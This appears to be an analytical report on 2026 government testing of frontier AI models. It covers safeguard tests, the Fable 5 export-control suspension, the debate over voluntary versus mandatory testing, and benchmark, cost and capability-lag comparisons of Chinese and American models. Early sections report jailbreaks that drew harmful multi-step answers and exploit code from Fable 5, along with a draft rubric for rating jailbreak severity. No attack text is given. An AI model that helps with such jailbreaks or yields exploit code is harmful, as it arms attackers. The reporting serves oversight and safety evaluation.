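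UK AISI had made some progress towards one, though. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads the institute's work on breaking safeguards, described the results in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). Within a few hours of getting access, his team had a jailbreak that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days it sometimes worked for harmful tasks in which the model used tools over several steps. Since Davies posted this on launch day, his team must have had access earlier, so Anthropic seems to have released Fable 5 after outside testers had already got part of the way through its safeguards. That was not necessarily reckless, because Anthropic doubts that any developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But under a voluntary system the developer alone decides whether such a result is good enough for launch.

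At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, the rules on what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic said the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, according to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon had raised the alarm, which Anthropic later confirmed. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE initially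 reported that it was unclear whether UK AISI's jailbreak had also played a part. Anthropic's timeline mentions only the Amazon report.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this result because of its dispute with the government, but CAISI or anyone else with Amazon's prompts could check it. If Anthropic is right, the order blocked foreign users from a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

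Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick described the two weeks of work with Anthropic as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

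CAISI's part in this is known mainly from one sentence by Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gave no scores or methods for these tests and did not claim that they persuaded the government to lift the controls. The tests may have helped, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which lifted the controls.

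If CAISI thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic reported, it is hard to see why CAISI's own department suspended the model over a narrow way around them. Officials may have overreacted or had concerns they did not share, or Anthropic's paraphrase may have left out qualifications in CAISI's finding. A one-page public summary from CAISI would probably settle the question.

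### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and the British testers

OpenAI also faced a restriction in June, when the government asked it to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 26 June the company received permission for a limited preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, companies and people who defend computer systems. It is unclear whether a CAISI test prompted the request.

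The episode fits poorly with Trump's order, which disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements. Three weeks after he signed it, one leading developer was waiting for permission to sell a new model and another for permission to restore one. The order does not seem to have been the legal basis in Anthropic's case, since the government used export controls, but that distinction may not reassure a company with a new model.

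The review of GPT-6 Astra went more smoothly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company had submitted the model for government review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News. OpenAI began the release on 3 September with a limited set of customers. The company had its own reason for caution, because *Path to Astra* (2026) had classed the model as OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety framework. CBS News does not connect the government's review to the staged release, and Altman's remark doesn't show whether the review led to any changes.

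In September, American policy on testing most clearly affected the United Kingdom. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cited a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Earlier that month, UK AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, Mythos 5.1, for the first time. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to that model. UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

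This could weaken CAISI's own work. The improvements of September 2025 came from joint testing with UK AISI, which is much better funded. UK AISI also publicly reported its partial jailbreak of Fable 5 the day the model came out. If American officials test first and the British get access late or not at all, the public may lose one of its better sources of information on American models.

### Consent or a legal duty

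The best argument for the voluntary system is that it already works to some extent. CAISI has carried out dozens of evaluations since 2024 without any law that forces companies to take part. Companies have also cooperated in ways that a law could not easily compel. Congress could order a company to hand over a model, but it would struggle to make the company's best engineers explain where the model is most likely to fail. Anthropic has offered engineers, tools and computing power, which are useful to a unit as small as CAISI. However, relying on a company's tools and computers makes CAISI a little less independent of that company.

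A compulsory review could also delay releases. OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 applies here, because defenders as well as attackers use models that are good at finding software flaws, and holding a model back slows the defenders down. Developers might wait a long time if they all needed a review from a small agency that keeps losing its directors. The White House makes a more political version of the argument, contrasting working "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it calls the Biden administration's top-down approach, JURIST reported.

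The main argument for a legal duty to submit models for testing is that companies can withdraw consent. UK AISI had long-standing arrangements with Anthropic and still missed Mythos 5.1. Nobody has reported that this broke any law or contract. CAISI is in a stronger position because American companies have more reason to stay on good terms with the US government, but its access also depends on their goodwill. A developer that has never signed an agreement can release a model without CAISI seeing it. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia who co-chairs the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised Trump's order because it still lets companies release powerful models under voluntary terms.

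Voluntary testing also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that submits its model early and waits for the results may lose weeks to a rival that doesn't. This may be one reason why Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Established companies can also benefit from rules that are expensive for smaller competitors to follow, so Anthropic's support is not decisive evidence that such rules are needed. But while its own product was suspended, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, which is unusual for a company.

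Anthropic wanted that power to come with a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, and said the June suspension had not met that standard. This looks like the strongest argument for a statute. The government already had voluntary testing in June but still used compulsion, through export controls, with little explanation and no public criteria. A good law would bind the government as well as the companies. It could specify which models need a test, how long the test may take, what evidence justifies stopping a release, and how a company can appeal.

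Opponents can reply that such a law would be premature because nobody yet has tests good enough to support a pass mark. Kapoor's point about agents supports this view, and so does the dispute between the government and Anthropic over how serious the jailbreak Amazon found was. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can discover it. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

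This objection is much stronger against a pass mark than against a duty to submit a model for testing. Congress could require developers to give CAISI access before release but let them decide whether to launch. Testing would then no longer depend on developers' consent, and the law would not overstate how good the tests are. The government could still use its existing powers to act on a serious finding, as it did in June, but it would have results from its own testers instead of a report from another company.

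A law requiring testing would not necessarily make the results public, and the draft House bill does not require publication. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests vehicles, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is fair for publication but works less well for access, because testers can buy a car but must rely on the developer for an unreleased model or a released one without its safeguards.

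The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change to the June 2026 framework. The NSA now helps write the standard and also applies it, and no outsider can catch its mistakes. The federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already work with classified material, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would add some time and cost, and developers would still choose whether to submit their models.

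The companies are meanwhile setting up their own checks under the White House accord. They promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (4 December 2026), a Czech news report. An independent committee that will assess whether they keep to the accord is due to meet by 31 January 2027.

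## Benchmark scores and running costs of Chinese models

CAISI publishes far more about Chinese models than about unreleased American ones, and four of its five assessments of Chinese models include general tests of software engineering, science and mathematics. In 2025 the Chinese models trailed the best American ones on nearly all of these tests. By mid-2026 they had almost caught up on exam-style questions but were still well behind on harder programming tasks. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that did similar work for less than DeepSeek's best model, but in 2026 DeepSeek's newest model was usually the cheaper one.

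### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

NIST reported that in the September 2025 tests, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

The 20% is probably a relative figure. In December, CAISI published scores for the same DeepSeek models alongside those of Kimi K2 Thinking. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 54.8%, a lead of 12 percentage points, or 22% more tasks. On the two hacking benchmarks, the best American model solved over 80% more. These relative gaps match the range of 20 to 80% in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). Reading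 "20% more" as 20 percentage points would overestimate the software gap and underestimate the hacking gap.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on five of the benchmarks that don't involve hacking. MMLU-Pro is a broad general-knowledge test, and the last two rows cover school mathematics competitions.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1 |
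|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| GPQA | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

"Dominates" seems too strong for these results. GPT-5 led V3.1 by less than a point on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 narrowly on GPQA's science questions and more clearly in mathematics. V3.1 outscored gpt-oss on all five tests, although gpt-oss did better on both hacking benchmarks. For a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, gpt-oss is the more relevant American comparison because, like V3.1, it is open-weight.

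The tests were also slightly out of date when NIST published them, because DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week. Tom's Hardware said this might make some of the results moot. CAISI's December table still had no scores for V3.2-Exp.

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It also found Kimi weaker than two older American models, GPT-5 and Opus 4, at software and hacking tasks that require many steps. Kimi scored 1.4 points higher than V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified and about 7 points higher on each of the mathematics tests.

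Kimi outscored GPT-5 on only one benchmark in CAISI's table, SMT 2025, a set of 58 problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. It scored 93.1% against GPT-5's 91.8%, a gap smaller than the 1.7 points that a single problem is worth. CAISI gave no uncertainties in December, but a rough standard error for a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.6 points for p around 0.92 and n = 58. The two models are therefore close on this test, and the result doesn't show that Kimi is better at mathematics. GPT-5's 7.6-point lead on OTIS-AIME 2025 calls for the same caution, because that test has only 30 problems.

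### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and called it the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated. In July it assessed GLM-5.2 on eight of those nine, including the hacking test CTF-Archive-Diamond. It dropped the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and added another hacking test, ExploitBench.

The next table combines the two assessments. Figures with a ± come from CAISI's July report and show one standard error. The others come from CAISI's page on V4 Pro, which gives whole percentages without uncertainties.

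| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 60 | 41 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79 | – | 63 | – | 46 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 79 | 73 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 75.3 ± 2.0 |
| FrontierScience | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 72 | 74 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 74.5 ± 3.1 |
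| GPQA-Diamond | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 91 | 87 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 92 | 90 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 98.6 ± 0.8 |

Chinese models have improved quickly on the tests CAISI has used throughout. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's R1 scored 25%, V3.1 scored 55% and V4 Pro scored 74%. American models improved too. On this benchmark, the best American model in CAISI's December 2025 table led the best Chinese one, Kimi K2 Thinking, by 10.5 points, and in July 2026 the best publicly released American model led by 12 points. CAISI may have changed some settings in between, so this comparison is approximate.

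The mathematics tests are now nearly useless for ranking these models, because every model in the July report scored at least 95% on all three. On GPQA-Diamond, most of the models scored around 90%, and GLM-5.2 was half a point ahead of Opus 4.8. The models differ mostly on PortBench, which tests tool rewriting, and on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Outside hacking, though, its scores are hardly distinguishable from those of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released two months earlier. GLM-5.2 was about one point ahead in science, less than two points ahead on SWE-Bench Verified and two points behind on PortBench, all differences smaller than the standard errors. Its clearest advantage was on the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, where CAISI had only an estimated score for V4 Pro. GLM-5.2's overall lead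 is therefore uncertain and may be mainly in hacking.

### Why the developers' own scores were higher

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old at the time. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

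One likely reason is that the training data included public test questions, which would raise scores on the public tests but not on the private ones. The results for V4 Pro seem to fit this pattern. It nearly tied Opus 4.6 on the public GPQA-Diamond, with 90% against 91%, but trailed on the private tests, with 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2 and 44% against 60% on PortBench.

However, CAISI's own data give some reason to doubt that contamination explains much of the gap. If contamination had inflated V4 Pro's public scores, then compared with an American model of similar overall ability, such as GPT-5.4 mini, V4 Pro should do better on public tests than on private ones. Instead, it beat GPT-5.4 mini by one point on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by three points on the private PortBench, although the difference is too small to mean much. GPT-5.4 mini could be equally contaminated, and CAISI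 has no score for it on ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with that run.

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but about the same on PortBench, which is private. If improving only on the public benchmark proved contamination, Anthropic's models would be contaminated too.

A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that GPQA-Diamond is now too easy to separate strong models, while PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are hard enough. Results on CTF-Archive-Diamond support this. The benchmark is public, yet V4 Pro scored 32% and Opus 4.6 scored 46%, about as large a gap as on the private tests. Testers could check for contamination directly by rewriting public questions and seeing whether a model's score falls, but CAISI's 2026 assessments don't include this check.

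The choice of tests also affects how good a model looks. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, and CAISI's clearest evidence against its claims comes from benchmarks that DeepSeek left out. A developer can make its model look better this way without falsifying anything. But CAISI's chart contrasting the two sets of results is selective too. One half shows the tests DeepSeek reported, and the other shows the tests from CAISI's suite on which V4 Pro lags. CAISI fixed its suite in advance, but it evidently chose the tests for that half by their results. The full table of nine benchmarks, in which V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, gives a fairer picture.

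Two other possible causes are the agent program and the answer format that CAISI uses in its tests. The standard agent program makes the comparison consistent, but a developer may get better results with a program designed for its own model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without Z.ai's answer format, a larger drop than the gap between any two models in the July mathematics results.

The token budget can also hold back a model that writes a lot. PortBench allows one million weighted tokens, so an agent that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning at each step can take at most 50 steps, while one that writes 5,000 can take up to 200. Both get fewer steps once CAISI counts the tokens they read. CAISI ran V4 Pro at its maximum reasoning setting, which may improve its decisions but uses up the budget faster. Opus 4.6 was also at its maximum, so the comparison isn't obviously unfair. Without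 a budget, the test would partly measure how much the tester was willing to spend. Z.ai made its own comparison "under similar token consumption", so it accepts the principle of comparing models at similar token use. It would help if CAISI published how often each model ran out of tokens, which would show whether a larger budget might change the ranking.

### Checking a private test

CAISI's strongest evidence comes from its private tests, which are the hardest to check. PortBench is the bigger problem because CAISI built it, ran it and reported the scores. So nobody else can tell whether its tasks are representative of software work or happen to suit American models. In May 2026 CAISI promised to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but its July report describes the test in only two sentences.

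The published standard errors put a rough upper limit on PortBench's size. Scores between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50, so if CAISI calculated the error in the usual way, a standard error of 5.4 points implies at most about (50 ÷ 5.4)² ≈ 86 independent results. A test of that size can detect only large gaps. If Opus 4.6 had about the same standard error as Opus 4.8, its 16-point lead over V4 Pro would be roughly 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, so the lead is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

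CAISI has responded to the suspicion of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its benchmark suite in advance. The suite could still have favoured areas where American models are strong, and CAISI hasn't published evidence of the commitment, such as a list dated before the tests. The suite also changes between assessments. CAISI gave no reason for leaving out ARC-AGI-2 in July, although this doesn't look like bias against China, because V4 Pro had done badly on it.

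ARC-AGI-2 scores are easier to verify because the ARC Prize Foundation holds the semi-private questions and could run the same models. The foundation's official scores would differ slightly from CAISI's even if both tests went perfectly, because CAISI averages over tasks and the foundation combines results differently. CAISI could make PortBench more credible by letting a body such as UK AISI rerun it, or by publishing old tasks once it has replaced them.

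Other testers have also built new tasks, with different results. In November 2026 A Security, an Israeli company that sells AI security tools, tested models on newly generated web applications that none of them could have trained on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 matched or beat all five American models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test covered only one kind of hacking, used later models and included none from Anthropic, but it is evidence that Chinese models' strong results don't always depend on having seen the questions.

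### General scores since July 2026

CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on hacking, so GLM-5.2 is the latest Chinese model with general capability scores from CAISI. Other organisations have continued testing, and their results show how much the choice of test affects the gap between American and Chinese models.

In early October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3% behind their American rivals, compared with 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the comparison used LiveBench, a public ranking based on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap is larger when measured by points lost, since Anthropic's model lost 16.6, about 12% fewer than DeepSeek's 18.9. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

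By late November, the best Chinese model was 28% behind on a different index. Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. American companies had also improved their models. The change from 3% to 28% therefore doesn't mean that China lost that much ground in two months.

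CAISI's published assessments also don't cover closed Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored GLM-5.2 at 152.7 on its capability index, with a range of 149.0 to 159.7, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max at 153.2. The two are effectively tied. Qwen3.7-Max came out a month earlier, but it is available only through a hosted service, so CAISI couldn't run it on its own servers.

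### The cost of a solved task

Price per token is a poor guide to what a model costs to use, because models need different numbers of tokens for the same task. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task is the measure that matters. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as Opus but offsets much of the difference by using fewer tokens to solve the same problem.

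CAISI compares costs per task. For V4 Pro, it first looked for an American model of similar quality. It excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two were also close on CAISI's combined ability scale, where V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini 749 ± 46. For each benchmark, CAISI then took the tasks that both models had solved and calculated:

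relative cost = average cost of V4 Pro on those tasks ÷ average cost of GPT-5.4 mini on the same tasks

A value above 1 means that V4 Pro costs more. CAISI made this comparison for seven of the nine benchmarks. It left out ARC-AGI-2 because of the technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini, and PortBench because CAISI's method can't yet handle partial scores. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven, and it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

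CAISI used these prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

Cached input is text that the model has already processed, such as the earlier steps of a long job. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and rereads 9.6 million cached ones would cost about $1.53 to run with V4 Pro and $1.92 with GPT-5.4 mini, so V4 Pro is 20% cheaper if both models use the same number of tokens. V4 Pro probably needed many more tokens than GPT-5.4 mini on the benchmark where it cost 41% more, and fewer on the one where it cost 53% less.

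CAISI compares costs only on tasks that both models solved, so a model does not look cheap just because it gives up early. But this leaves out what users pay for failed attempts. Suppose two models each try ten tasks and solve the same five for $1 each. On the other five, one model stops after spending $0.50 per task and the other after spending $4. CAISI's method would rate them as equally expensive, but the total bills would be $7.50 and $25.

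CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it rented but calculated the model's costs from DeepSeek's list prices. A company that avoids DeepSeek's service for security reasons would pay for its own hardware or another provider instead, so its costs could be quite different from CAISI's figures.

### Which American model to compare with

In the 2025 comparison, however, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to perform similarly on 13 benchmarks. NIST reported this under the heading that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", although the figure came from one American model and one DeepSeek model.

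The result reversed even though DeepSeek charged more per token. A Princeton University page, *DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025)*, lists V3.1 at $0.60 per million input tokens and $1.70 per million output tokens. By May 2026, V4 Pro cost nearly three times as much for new input and twice as much for output. V4 Pro was a better model, so CAISI compared it with a different American one, and the relative cost depended on OpenAI's prices and efficiency as well as DeepSeek's. CAISI reported an average for 2025 but only a range and a count for 2026, so the exact change in relative cost can't be calculated.

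DeepSeek can look cheap or expensive depending on which model it is compared with. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) compared DeepSeek's V4 Flash with Opus 4.8 and found that output costing $25 from Anthropic cost 28 cents from DeepSeek. This 99% discount is per token and relative to one of the most expensive American models. CAISI's approach is better for a buyer who only needs V4 Pro's level of ability, because that buyer would compare V4 Pro with a cheap American model rather than with Opus.

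CAISI's filter excludes American models with high token prices before CAISI measures anything, so it could miss one that costs less per task because it needs far fewer tokens. This would favour DeepSeek. The filter also doesn't require the American model to be open-weight, so the comparison doesn't help a company that wants to host or modify a model itself. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance the market wants. CAISI could test that claim by comparing V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 with the best American open-weight model, but it has not published such a comparison for either.

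CAISI's latest cost comparison is from May 2026, as it published none for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and prices have changed a lot since. According to Axios, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for high-volume work, by 80% at the end of July. DeepSeek made a 75% discount permanent during the year, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's V4-Flash is the cheapest well-known AI model to run*. If that discount applied to the prices CAISI used for V4 Pro, the model would have been at least 65% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks.

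A Security's November test provides more recent costs, but only for finding vulnerabilities. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 for each confirmed vulnerability it found, while the American models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM 5.3 cost $10.49, slightly more than the cheapest American model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures leave out some of the system's running costs, and the company calculated GLM's cost from official prices but the others from actual spending. Even so, GLM cost about thirteen times as much as DeepSeek, which suggests that Chinese models vary too much in cost to be treated as a single price category.

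## How many months Chinese models trail American ones

CAISI combines each model's benchmark scores into one estimate of ability, then finds the earlier American model with about the same ability. The time between the two releases is the Chinese model's capability lag. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, it estimated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which works out to a lag of about six months. Several other measures give about four months, partly because they calculate the lag differently.

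A couple of months can matter for policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow AI development by no more than their companies' lead over China's. Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### From test scores to one scale

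CAISI can't compare its 35 models by averaging their scores, because they have not all taken the same tests. Older models were tested on benchmarks that have since become too easy or been dropped from the main tables, and some newer models are missing scores. Item response theory (IRT) avoids this problem by estimating how hard each task is along with how capable each model is, so a model that has taken only hard tests doesn't look weak just because its scores are low.

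CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic model:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the AI model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the model succeeds. That probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 100% as ability increases beyond that. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of every model on every task. It says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well.

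In May, CAISI gave five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equal weight in the fit, and each benchmark equal weight within its field. If every task had counted the same, long benchmarks would have dominated, since SWE-Bench Verified has 489 problems and OTIS-AIME 2025 has 30. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine main benchmarks, so it may have carried a fifth of the weight alone. The exact shares are unclear because the fit used 16 benchmarks, including some older tests.

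Tests with equal weight can still have unequal influence on a model's estimated ability. In this formula, the information about a model's ability from one attempt at a task is p(1 − p), where p is its chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and about 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time. V4 Pro scored around 96% on the mathematics tests, so they contributed little to its estimate. The estimate depended much more on the harder tests, where V4 Pro trailed the leading American models most.

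CAISI reports models' abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The May report gives the scale as three times the odds per 200 points, rounding down from about 3.16, the square root of 10.

### A worked example

On this scale, the formula becomes:

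probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−(lead ÷ 400))

where the lead is the model's score minus the difficulty of the task. Take a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. Its difficulty must equal V4 Pro's score, 800. GPT-5.5 scores 1260, so its lead is 460 points. Its odds are 10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15, or about 14.1 to 1, and its chance of success is 14.1 ÷ 15.1, or about 93%. The other models work the same way:

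| Model | Score (95% interval) | Lead over V4 Pro | Odds on the task | Chance of solving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 | +460 | 14.1 | 93% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 | +199 | 3.1 | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 | −51 | 0.75 | 43% |

The effect of the 460-point gap depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro has a 90% chance of solving an easy task, GPT-5.5 has about a 99% chance, a difference few users would notice. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving a hard task, GPT-5.5 has about a 61% chance.

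The factor of 14 applies to a single task, and the gap on a whole benchmark is usually smaller. On ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so their odds of success differ by a factor of about 4.4. A benchmark includes some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can, which brings the two models' average scores closer.

V4 Pro is also about level with GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released only a month earlier. This match doesn't affect the capability lag, which is measured from the first American model to reach a given ability.

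### From the scale to months

CAISI gives no formula for the lag, but both reports compare release dates. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, a little over eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, six months and five days after GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025.

The margins of error on the scores add little uncertainty to the estimated lag. If GPT-5 is level with V4 Pro at about 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points in the eight and a half months up to GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's 28-point margin equals about half a month. These margins don't measure how much the estimate would change with a different set of tests.

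In the July report, CAISI also fitted a straight trend line to each country's frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, because o1 was the first frontier model to reason at length before answering. The lines show each country's overall progress, but a single Chinese release can be well above or below China's line.

### Other measures and why they differ

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it has used to compare Chinese models with American ones and, more recently, open-weight models with closed ones. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, made its own estimate using data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes people. Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

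| Source | Comparison | Gap | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months | April 2026 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | about 6 months | June 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to about the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
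| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | about 4.4 months | data to 1 September 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis | Best Chinese and best American models | 47 points against 65 | November 2026 |

The counting rules may explain much of the gap between six months and four. CAISI counts from the release of the American model that the Chinese one matched. Epoch AI counts from the day before the release of a closed model significantly better than the open-weight one. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but the next clearly stronger American model may have been Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026. Counting from then, GLM-5.2 was a little over four months behind when it came out.

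CAISI and Epoch AI largely agree on how good GLM-5.2 is. On Epoch AI's index, it scores about one point below GPT-5.2, well within the margin of error. So CAISI's finding that the two models are level doesn't depend on its private tests or its choice of weights.

Epoch AI also sets a low bar for a match. It refits the index many times on resampled data and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raises the average lag from four months to six. However, Epoch AI averages the lag over every day of the period, including the weeks before an ageing Chinese model was replaced, which makes the lag longer than if it were measured only on release days.

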